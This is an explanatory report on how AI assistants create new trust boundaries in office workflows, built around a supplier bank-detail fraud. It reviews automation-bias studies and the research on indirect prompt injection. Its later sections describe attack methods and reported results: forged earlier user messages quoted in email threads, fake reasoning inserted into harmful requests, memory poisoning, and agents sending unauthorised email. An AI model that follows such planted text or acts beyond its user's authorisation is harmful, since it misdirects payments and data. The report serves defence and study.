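# Trust boundaries between people, AI assistants and business processes, and how attackers exploit the handoffs

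## What is a trust boundary, and where does an AI assistant add new ones?

A trust boundary is a point where data or a request passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust, so someone should check it there. The term comes from software security, but it also applies to office work now that many employees leave part of their reading to AI assistants. An assistant here is a language-model system that reads material for a user and returns summaries, rankings, drafts or recommendations. It becomes an agent when it also takes actions, such as sending an email or editing a record.

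An employee reads the assistant's summary, makes a decision and passes it to a colleague or to a business system that pays an invoice, rejects a job applicant or issues a refund. A handoff occurs each time one party passes information, a draft or a decision to the next. The person who receives it tends to assume that someone earlier has checked the content. An outsider who knows this can insert a false claim near the start of the chain and let the firm's own procedures carry it to the end.

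### Trust boundaries in threat modelling

Threat modelling means examining a design as an attacker would, before the product ships. Engineers draw a data-flow diagram, with shapes for the parts of a system and arrows for the data moving between them. They then mark the trust boundaries, the places where the level of trust changes, often with a dashed red line. Examples in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* include the boundary between the public internet and a private network, and the one between ordinary programs and the core of the operating system. A request that crosses a trust boundary often needs authentication, which checks who is asking, and authorisation, which checks whether they may have what they asked for. Engineers may have to treat data that crosses it as untrusted, and either validate it or block it. Attackers focus on these boundaries more than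 on any other places, according to Microsoft's *Trust boundary*, a page on how to draw them.

In an online shop, for example, the customer's browser returns an order form that includes the price. The shop originally supplied that price, but customers can alter anything in their own browsers, so a careful shop ignores the returned price and looks it up again in its own catalogue.

The term "trust boundary" is about two decades old. In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the threat-modelling author Adam Shostack finds a proper definition in the 2003 edition of a Microsoft programming manual and no mention of the term in the 2002 edition. He has since dropped the word "trust" from his textbook because some learners got stuck on what it meant, as he explains in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries* on the same blog. That post also notes that people use "boundary"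 for a location, for the policy that should hold there, and for the system that enforces the policy. An office can easily have the location without the policy or a system to enforce it.

### Provenance and the confused deputy

Provenance is the record of who wrote a piece of information and what anyone has done to it since. Suppose a man telephones a company, tells the receptionist that he works for its bank, and leaves a number. The receptionist writes a note for the finance director: "The bank rang, please call back on this number." The note doesn't mention that the only evidence for the caller's identity was his own claim, so the director now has a colleague's word that the bank rang.

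A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so its engineers gave it permission to write files in the compiler's directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

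Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers sometimes have good reason to send output elsewhere. It cannot carry a list of sensitive files either, because someone would have to update the list whenever a new file appeared. The debugging code was correct when it was written, but became unsafe when the engineers later added a permission for a different purpose. Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters", the customer and the company, and cannot indicate whose authority it is using for a particular write. His solution is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises access to it, so that customers can hand over only the access they already have.

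An assistant connected to a firm's databases is in much the same position as the compiler. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes free security guidance, applies Hardy's term "confused deputy" to agents in its threat catalogue *Agentic AI* (2025). An agent that can query a database may have wider privileges than the person instructing it, and an attacker can then use the agent to get data they could not get from the database directly.

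### One supplier's email, four handoffs

A firm receives an email, apparently from one of its suppliers, asking it to pay future invoices into a new bank account. An AI assistant summarises the email. An accounts clerk reads the summary and has the assistant draft a change request. A manager approves the request, and the payment system sends the next payment to the new account. The email may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, or it may come from a criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox or registered a similar address.

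Before the firm had an assistant, the clerk read outside email directly and might notice an unfamiliar address or an odd turn of phrase. With an assistant, outside text crosses two trust boundaries instead of one. It first enters the assistant, where no employee is looking, and the clerk then receives words written by the firm's own software. The second boundary is easy to overlook because both sides of it are inside the company, even though the content crossing it still comes from outside.

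By the time an email reaches the assistant, the mail system has at most checked whether it came through a server authorized to send for that address and whether it resembles known spam. A message from a hijacked mailbox passes the first check because it does come through an authorized server. Nobody has checked the claim about the bank account. Whoever connected the assistant to the inbox assumed that anything that got past the spam filter was safe for the assistant to read.

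The assistant then gives the clerk a summary. Even if the summary describes the email accurately, it provides no evidence about the account. The clerk is likely to assume that the assistant would have mentioned anything unusual, and may even assume that it compared the request with the supplier's existing record. A firm could set up an assistant to make that comparison, but the clerk can't tell whether it happened unless the summary reports it and the clerk can open the record. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less checking than the evidence warrants.

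Next the clerk sends the draft to the manager. The clerk may have checked the draft against the summary and taken the matching account numbers as confirmation, although both documents derive from the same email. The clerk has established only that the form is complete. The manager sees a finished form from the accounts department and assumes the clerk has phoned the supplier, but the clerk may believe that somebody makes that call at the manager's approval stage.

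Finally, the approval reaches the payment system, which checks the manager's login and spending authority, the format of the account number, and perhaps that different people requested and approved the change. It doesn't check who owns the account, because its designers left that to the staff. Once the change goes through, later payments go to the new account without another check of who owns it.

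Every party here has checked something, but nobody has made an independent check, which uses a source that neither the attacker nor the assistant could have influenced. Calling the supplier on a phone number already on file would be an independent check. The same gap can occur between pieces of software. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker keeps passing a request between agents that depend on each other until the system grants elevated access "under the assumption of prior validation".

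Microsoft recommends that engineers challenge the security assumptions behind a design, such as the assumption that all authenticated users mean well, and ask what happens if they are false. "Someone has already checked this account number" is one such assumption, but a conventional diagram may not show it. In University of Minnesota course notes on data-flow diagrams, a system's users usually appear as external entities near the edge of the drawing, among the things the designer does not get to design. The clerk and the manager would be placed there, although in this example they are in the middle of the chain and between them receive two of the four handoffs.

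### How the claim gains authority without gaining evidence

The wording of the claim changes on its way through the firm. The phrases below are invented, but ordinary.

| Where the claim stands | Wording | Who appears to vouch for it | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | "We have changed banks. Please use the account below." | An outside sender | The sender's word |
| Summary | "The supplier has changed its bank details." | The firm's assistant | The same email |
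| Change request | "Update supplier's account, as notified." | The accounts clerk | The same email |
| Approval | "Approved." | The manager | The same email |
| Payment record | The account number on file | The firm | The same email |

Most of the damage happens when the assistant summarises the email. A claim becomes a statement of fact because the summary leaves out the words "the sender says", as the receptionist's note did. A summary that began "An email from this address claims" would have kept the provenance. Each person who then handles the claim adds their own authority to it. The clerk's "as notified" implies a source but doesn't show that only the assistant has read it, and the manager's approval mentions no source at all. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, calls this failure "untrusted data becoming authority" and includes provenance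 labels among its proposed defences.

An investigator tracing the payment backwards would find a manager's valid approval and a clerk's properly completed form. To learn that both relied on an outsider's unsupported claim, the investigator would need to compare the original email with the summary, which the firm may not have kept.

### Errors, manipulated answers and manipulated actions

So far the assistant has done nothing wrong. It accurately reported a false email, and the fraud would have worked in much the same way if the clerk had read the email and believed it. But the assistant can also fail in three ways that make matters worse, and these call for different remedies.

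The assistant may make mistakes without any outsider being involved. It may mix up two suppliers in a long thread, miscopy a digit, or leave out the line in which a genuine supplier asked the firm to ring and confirm. Such an error can spread to other agents. In an OWASP example, one agent misreads an anomaly in a financial transaction as legitimate, and other agents validate that reading and act on it. But no attacker chooses where the money goes in these cases, so a miscopied account number will often belong to nobody and the payment will bounce.

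An outsider may instead manipulate what the assistant tells its user. OWASP describes a version of the supplier example in which an attacker causes a business assistant to replace a vendor's real bank details with the attacker's own. The user trusts the answer and sends the money to the attacker. This is worse than a fraudulent email because the vendor doesn't have to appear to have requested a change. The clerk asks for a familiar supplier's details and gets the wrong ones. A person still makes the payment, so they can still stop it by checking the details against a source other than the assistant.

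Or the outsider may manipulate what the assistant does. If the firm lets the assistant edit supplier records, an email could cause it to change the account number directly, without giving the clerk a draft to read or the manager a request to refuse. The assistant is then a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, acting for both the firm and the author of the email. OWASP calls this tool misuse and stresses that the agent stays within its permissions. In one of its examples, an attacker tricks a booking system into reserving 500 seats when the customer needed one. Staff may have nothing to read until the action is complete, so careful reading offers little protection, and the firm has to limit what the assistant is permitted to do.

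Outsiders usually manipulate an assistant through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the assistant will read so that it follows the author of the material instead of its user. According to UT Austin, the attacker controls the prompt itself in a direct injection, whereas in an indirect one the attacker controls a file, web page, email or other item that the assistant reads later. The attacker therefore needs no password or access to the firm's systems. In the supplier example, an attacker could make the attempt just by emailing the accounts department, and the clerk, who sees only the summary, might never see the instructions.

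### Human trust as a separate entry on OWASP's list

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December, after more than a year of work with over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. The expert board that evaluated it included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Corporate security programmes commonly use OWASP's older lists as a baseline, so security teams are likely to pay attention to a risk that has its own entry, even if they might otherwise have left it to the training department.

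Most of the ten entries, such as hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory, concern the agent and the software around it. Entry ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", concerns the person who relies on what the agent tells them. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes it as the abuse of user trust and authority bias (the readiness to defer to whatever appears authoritative) to get unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the list's leaders, gives the attacker's methods as deception, emotional manipulation and "fake explainability", which means a made-up justification that looks like the agent's reasoning.

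His example is again a supplier payment. An attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's stored memory, a technique known as memory poisoning, and the entry distorts the assistant's check of the policy requirements. The assistant then assures a finance employee that the payment is safe because it has verified those requirements, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. The assistant has passed on both a false claim and a false report that someone has checked it, and the employee was already inclined to believe that a check had been done.

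ASI09 overlaps with other entries on the list. The planted memory in that example is also covered by ASI06, and an attacker who uses an injected instruction to alter a summary has also committed what the list calls agent goal hijack, ASI01. Those entries describe how the attacker gets control of the agent's output, while ASI09 describes how that output then does harm through an employee authorised to approve the payment. The distinction matters because a firm can restrict an agent to writing text and still lose money when someone acts on that text. ASI09 does not cover an assistant's plain mistakes, since nobody is exploiting anything; OWASP's separate list for language-model applications covers them under "misinformation".

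It is harder to judge how much real harm lies behind the entry. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario insist in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they attach a named incident or exploit to six of them, but ASI09 is among the four that have none. The payment stories that illustrate it are hypothetical scenarios: OWASP's swapped vendor details, Sotiropoulos's false verification, and a similar case from the security vendor SecureFlag, in which a finance manager approves an urgent transfer after an assistant has read a poisoned invoice. They show a plausible way for an outsider's text to lead to a payment from a firm's bank account, and the entry is best read as the judgement of a large group of specialists that this is worth guarding against.

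## Why do people act on summaries and drafts they have not checked?

In the supplier example, an attacker wrote the false email, but the clerk could still have phoned the supplier. The clerk didn't call because the summary read well, earlier summaries had been right, and other work was waiting. People leave AI summaries and drafts unchecked for the same reasons when no one is attacking them, and psychologists were studying this habit before language models existed.

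### Automation bias before and after language models

Automation bias, or accepting a system's output with too little checking, leads to two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system did not flag. For example, a clerk makes an error of commission by copying a wrong account number from a summary, and an error of omission by not ringing the supplier because the summary mentioned nothing odd.

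Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later in hospitals. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists had the image in front of them and the training to judge it, whereas a clerk who reads a summary may not have the original email on the screen.

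Language models could plausibly make the bias worse, because they write fluently whether they are right or wrong. They also give advice on every subject in the same voice, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, so a reader without expertise in the subject has little basis for judging whether the advice is right. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether language models worsen the bias. Recent experiments show more about which safeguards fail.

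A course in AI literacy did not make physicians immune to errors in ChatGPT's advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course and could choose to consult ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) on six fictitious cases. About 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

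General warnings that AI can be wrong do little to reduce people's reliance on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice false AI answers while doing a task. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A person can be sceptical and still not check, or check and miss the error. In one of the experiments, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, though few researchers have tested them.

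Some experiments find much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The experiment measured only errors of commission. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

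An accounts clerk who knows the suppliers may therefore do better than an online volunteer. But the radiologists were also experts working in their own field, so expertise alone can't be the explanation. Effort also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

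### What people read first

An AI office assistant typically shows its summary first, and the reader has to click to see the original. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that order in *First Impressions*, using Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

The researchers recruited 278 adults in the United States online and asked them to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants first saw the seller's title, picture and description. Some then saw the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, while others saw the reviews first. After each of these three stages, participants rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers rewrote real summaries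 to produce a positive and a negative version of each, and chose either favourable or unfavourable reviews. In half of the possible combinations, the summary and the reviews contradicted each other.

The researchers measured a source's influence by how far a participant's rating moved in the source's direction just after that source appeared. The summary shifted ratings by 0.64 of a point on average. The coefficients in their model imply about 0.89 of a point when the summary came before the reviews and about 0.39 when it came after them. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, especially when they came first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews.

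So a summary can set someone's first opinion, but the original text can still correct it if the person reads it. Everyone in this experiment saw the reviews. Ordinary users often don't open the original text. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

Participants also seemed to underestimate how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the reviews as by far the most helpful source and the AI summaries as equal to the seller's description. Yet in about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance. If it also occurs in offices, a clerk could base a decision on a summary and sincerely report giving it little weight.

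This is weaker evidence than the effect of order. The analysis was exploratory, and the paper reports that the summary had more influence in 27–28% of cases, while its own breakdown of right and wrong rankings implies about 39%. Participants also ranked the sources by helpfulness rather than influence, and someone might reasonably call a detailed review more helpful than a short summary that had already changed their mind.

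Unlike office workers, the participants in the shopping task had no money at stake and no manager to answer to, and they could read all four reviews in a minute or two. They were forming an opinion of a camera, whereas the clerk has to establish a fact, such as whether an account belongs to a supplier. The rewritten summaries were also more one-sided than real ones. Employees might read more carefully because they answer for the result, or less carefully because they have 60 emails waiting. The order effect is the finding most likely to carry over, since office software also tends to put the summary first, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

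### How often are AI summaries wrong?

Skipping the check would be reasonable if the summaries were nearly always right. In the best-known test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. According to the EBU, 45% of the 2,709 answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited source did not support. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers. In one of them, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

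The broadcasters used the free versions of these products in May and June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both of which are now old. In the BBC's part of the test, the proportion of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the proportion with a significant inaccuracy from 31% to 25%. The earlier round used paid versions of three of the four assistants, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

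Later tests still found many errors. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 produced results close to the international ones. In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which is a reason for caution. It also reported that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is right, readers who judge answers by their polish will tend to trust the wrong ones. These tests used different questions and graders, so they don't establish whether 2026 models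 make fewer mistakes than 2025 models.

None of these figures is an error rate for summaries of a single email. To answer a news question, an assistant has to find sources and work out which are current, whereas an assistant summarising an email already has the text. A test by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, came a little closer to summarising. Every day for a month, he asked seven chatbots to summarise five news stories and link to them. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that 311 of the links led to a real article, and that only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. But the chatbots also had to find these stories, and one person marked the results.

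Summarising a research paper is closer to summarising an office document, because the model receives the text. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports that Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of papers with the originals and with experts' digests, and found that the models tended to exaggerate claims and overgeneralise. For example, a summary might present a result that held for one group of patients as if it applied to all patients. The assistant that dropped "the sender says" from the supplier's email made a similar mistake.

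Readers get little warning of this from a text's style. Akpinar and colleagues showed research abstracts to 69 people with training in machine learning, most of whom held or were working towards a doctorate. The participants could not reliably tell which abstracts a model had written or edited, but they were confident in their guesses. They gave the highest ratings, including for trustworthiness, to abstracts written by a person and polished by a model. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards, so text from a stronger model would probably be at least as hard to detect.

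### What a check costs and what it saves

A sensible reader weighs the time a check takes against the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose 2% of an assistant's summaries contain an error, each uncaught error costs the firm £200, and a check catches 80% of errors. The average check saves 0.02 × £200 × 0.8 = £3.20. A five-minute check by a clerk whose time costs £30 an hour costs £2.50, so the firm gains an average of 70p per check.

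Now suppose the firm buys a better assistant, with an error rate of 0.5%. A check still costs £2.50 but now saves only £0.80 on average. The break-even point is an error rate of about 1.6%, and below that checking loses money on average. At these rates, a clerk who checks 100 summaries has about a two-in-three chance of finding no errors. It is therefore sensible to stop checking, and a clerk who does so need not be lazy or gullible.

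The effort of checking also affects behaviour in experiments. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to corroborate. Blanchard and colleagues found that source citations, which make checking easier, tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations without sources could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Such explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

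The calculation treats errors as random, but an attacker's false claim is deliberate. If the clerk handles 10,000 summaries a year with the better assistant and nobody checks them, random errors will cost the firm about £10,000 a year. Checking them all would cost £25,000 and prevent only £8,000 of those losses, so the firm saves £17,000 a year by not checking. If an attacker then gets one false payment of £50,000 into the queue, the loss cancels almost three years of those savings.

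A check with the same 80% chance of catching the fraud would be worth £40,000 on average for that one item. Checking everything would then pay for itself if such attacks came more often than about once in 23,500 summaries, or roughly once every two years and four months at this firm. The clerk can't learn the actual rate of attacks from experience, because years may pass without one. After long runs of correct summaries, the clerk comes to see checking as a waste of time, which helps the attacker. A more reliable assistant can leave the firm more exposed to fraud if staff respond by checking less.

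Even the 80% figure is too high here, because a clerk who compares the summary with the email will find a digit that the assistant miscopied but won't discover that the email itself is false. Discovering that requires an independent check, which may well take longer than five minutes.

### Why people edit a draft and leave its facts alone

People may fix the problems they can see in a draft and then send it, feeling that they have reviewed it, without checking its facts. They can notice an awkward opening or a cold tone just by reading the draft, but to notice a wrong account number they have to check another record.

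Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. By those figures, between four and eight physicians edited a typical faulty draft but left the error in place. All but one of the 20 sent at least one reply that contained an error, Medical Economics reports. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

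Physicians who miss the errors this often catch only 25% to 35% of them. At that rate, the five-minute check in the calculation above would save £1.00 to £1.40 even with the less reliable assistant, so it would no longer be worth its cost. A firm that counts every edited draft as checked will greatly overestimate its protection.

The simulation involved only 20 physicians and no real patients. In real clinics, staff seem less willing to accept what the model writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts and nearly always edited those they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but a count of edits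 does not separate corrected doses from friendlier greetings.

### The case for relying on the assistant

People rely on work they haven't checked all the time, usually with good reason. A manager who repeated every step of a clerk's work would not need the clerk. Distrust can also make decisions worse. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, although incorrect advice left people worse off than no advice. The cadets and members of the public also lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice, which they did more often than they followed bad advice.

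Checking can easily use up the time that an assistant saves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that New York University researchers found AI drafts shortened clinicians' response times by about 20 seconds a message. A single five-minute check would use up the time saved on 15 such messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. Requiring staff to check everything would therefore remove much of the reason for having the assistant, and busy staff would probably stop complying.

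This is a good argument against checking every summary of a meeting or a routine enquiry, where mistakes do little harm and no outsider gains from them. It is much weaker for changes of bank details, which are rare and where a mistake can be very expensive. If a £50,000 payment is at stake and a five-minute phone call has the same 80% chance of catching a fraud, the call is worth making when the chance that the request is false is more than 1 in 16,000.

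## Why can an outsider's text change what an assistant says?

In the supplier example, the assistant accurately summarised a false email. An outsider who uses indirect prompt injection can change the summary itself, including what it reports about emails from other people. This works because a language model receives its user's request and the outsider's document through the same input, and no mechanism in the model reliably keeps them apart.

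### From an email to a sequence of tokens

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email. The software around the model assembles a single text from the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the contents of the inbox. It then cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a number. The model uses the whole list of numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the list and runs the calculation again. The added tokens make up the summary.

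Any token in the list can affect the result, whoever wrote it. The emails have to affect the summary, but the clerk wants them to supply only the facts and wants the request alone to determine the task. A sentence in an email that reads like a request can influence the task too, because the model has no separate input for requests.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of the attack. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process an outsider's web page or email to running a stranger's program. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Bing Chat read the page open in a user's browser and followed instructions there that the user could not see. In some cases it then searched for more evidence to support a claim planted in those instructions. The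 researchers described the model as a layer between people and information that attackers could manipulate. An attacker could, for instance, make it summarize another sender's email incorrectly. They showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would work.

### Role labels and access rights

The software labels each piece of text by its source: the standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's own replies, or material that arrives through tools, such as emails and web pages. Developers train the model to give these sources different authority, so that it obeys the user and treats tool material only as information.

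The operating system enforces access rights on a computer. In Hardy's story of the compiler, it checked whether the compiler had permission to write to a file. Without that permission, the write would have failed whatever the customer had typed. No such check enforces a role label. The label is more tokens in the same list, and the model weighs it along with everything else. The software can stop an outsider from inserting a genuine label, but it can't stop the outsider from writing the way a user would.

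Training adjusts the model's probabilities over many examples. This makes the model much more likely to give the labels their intended weight, but offers no guarantee for text unlike those examples. A model may learn to resist attacks by tracking where text came from, which would also protect it against unfamiliar attacks, or by recognising common attacks, such as requests to send out password files. A model that only recognises common attacks would score very well on a fixed test but do poorly against an attacker who keeps rewriting the text. Nasr and colleagues observed that pattern in 2025, when human testers often achieved success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

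### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models to see whether they track the labels. As a model processes a token, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers that represent the token in its context. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to work out the label from those numbers. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the trace that a label leaves. They call its output for the user role "Userness":

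Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

Here h_t stands for the model's internal numbers at token t. High Userness means these numbers resemble those the model computes for text that really carries the user label.

The researchers then took messages that people had written to chatbots and relabelled them as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the four models tested, whereas it would have fallen to about zero if the label had determined it. The style of the text had a stronger effect than the label.

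To test whether Userness predicts which attacks succeed, Ye and colleagues gave an agent web pages to summarise that contained a hidden command to send a confidential file to an outsider. They varied only the words around the command, using 212 framings, some of which declared that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose almost steadily from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness can be measured before the agent starts its answer.

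A framing that raises Userness might also make the command more persuasive in some other way, so this result alone doesn't prove that role confusion causes the failures. But Userness still predicted success among framings that declared the same role. In a more direct test of style, the researchers added false reasoning to harmful requests, written like the notes a model makes for itself before answering. These requests got harmful answers 61% of the time, compared with 10% when the researchers rephrased the same arguments in a different style. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones.

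The researchers took the internal measurements from four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger models to future work. A better-defended model might separate the roles more cleanly or might just recognise more attacks, and its success rate on a benchmark would not show which.

### Does the impossibility argument prove "always"?

Even if a developer eliminated role confusion, so that the model never mistook an outsider's words for its user's, an outsider could still lie to it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) build their argument on this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The sentence about approval contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands would not catch it. The sentence is an attack if it is false, but if it is true, the agent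 should process the refund.

The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, including who asked for it, whose data it involves and who authorised it.
2. The agent can verify some of these facts, but has to take others from the text it reads.
3. An attacker can sometimes produce exactly the text the agent would see if the request were legitimate, without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
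4. An agent with identical information in two situations must act with the same probability in both.

If that probability is *p*, the agent wrongly pays on a false approval with probability *p* and wrongly refuses a genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more. A smarter model has the same limit because the information it would need is missing.

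The proof is sound, but it doesn't follow that agents will always fall for attacks. An agent that never acts on an unverified claim has *p* = 0 and never makes the false payment, but it also refuses every genuine request it can't verify. The firm can choose which of these two errors to accept. Suppose a wrongly refused refund costs £20 of staff time, a false payment costs £50,000, and a fraction *q* of the unverified claims are false. Refusing is cheaper when 50,000*q* exceeds 20(1 − *q*), or when more than about one claim in 2,500 is false.

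Verification can also remove the problem for a particular action. If the agent can consult the department head's own approval record, the genuine and false cases no longer look alike, and the theorem doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem "does not prove that such a pair exists in every deployment." To get "always", they need a further premise, that whatever checks the agent has, some action remains open to a lie it can't distinguish from the truth. They argue informally that attackers can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them. That is plausible for an agent with broad freedom to act, but the premise implies only that some action stays exposed. A firm could verify every change of bank details and leave only routine acknowledgements open to deception.

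The trade-off is also much weaker for summaries than for actions. An assistant that writes "the sender says the department head approved this" is right whether or not the approval is genuine. It goes wrong only if it drops the attribution, as the assistant in the supplier example did.

Their experiments show how far current agents are from this limit. The researchers generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that someone had already authorised the recipient's assistant to reply. Two of Meta's detection tools were little better than chance at telling the versions apart, which is unsurprising because Meta trained them to spot commands. When the user had asked only for a summary, the model Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 49.8% of the emails without the false claim, and the claim raised that rate to 54.0%.

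Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to far fewer of the original false emails, under 1%. The researchers then had a second instance of the model rewrite the emails in response to each failure, in three series of up to 15 versions for each of 150 scenarios. This attack succeeded in 96.7% of cases. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it lower in the thread, so that the permission seemed to come from the user. The best of these emails also worked unchanged in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

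These rates are somewhat inflated because the attacking model could read the agent's standing instructions, and those instructions told the agent to send email without asking the user whenever that seemed appropriate. An assistant that had to ask first would have given the user a chance to say no. In a different test, a colleague's email mixed an authorised request with an unauthorised one. GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorised message in 34% of cases, but in none when the user had stated that outside communication needed approval.

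### A public contest with 272,000 attempts

The largest public test of these attacks is a three-week contest run by the security firm Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of the roughly 272,000 attempts left after the organisers removed duplicates, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

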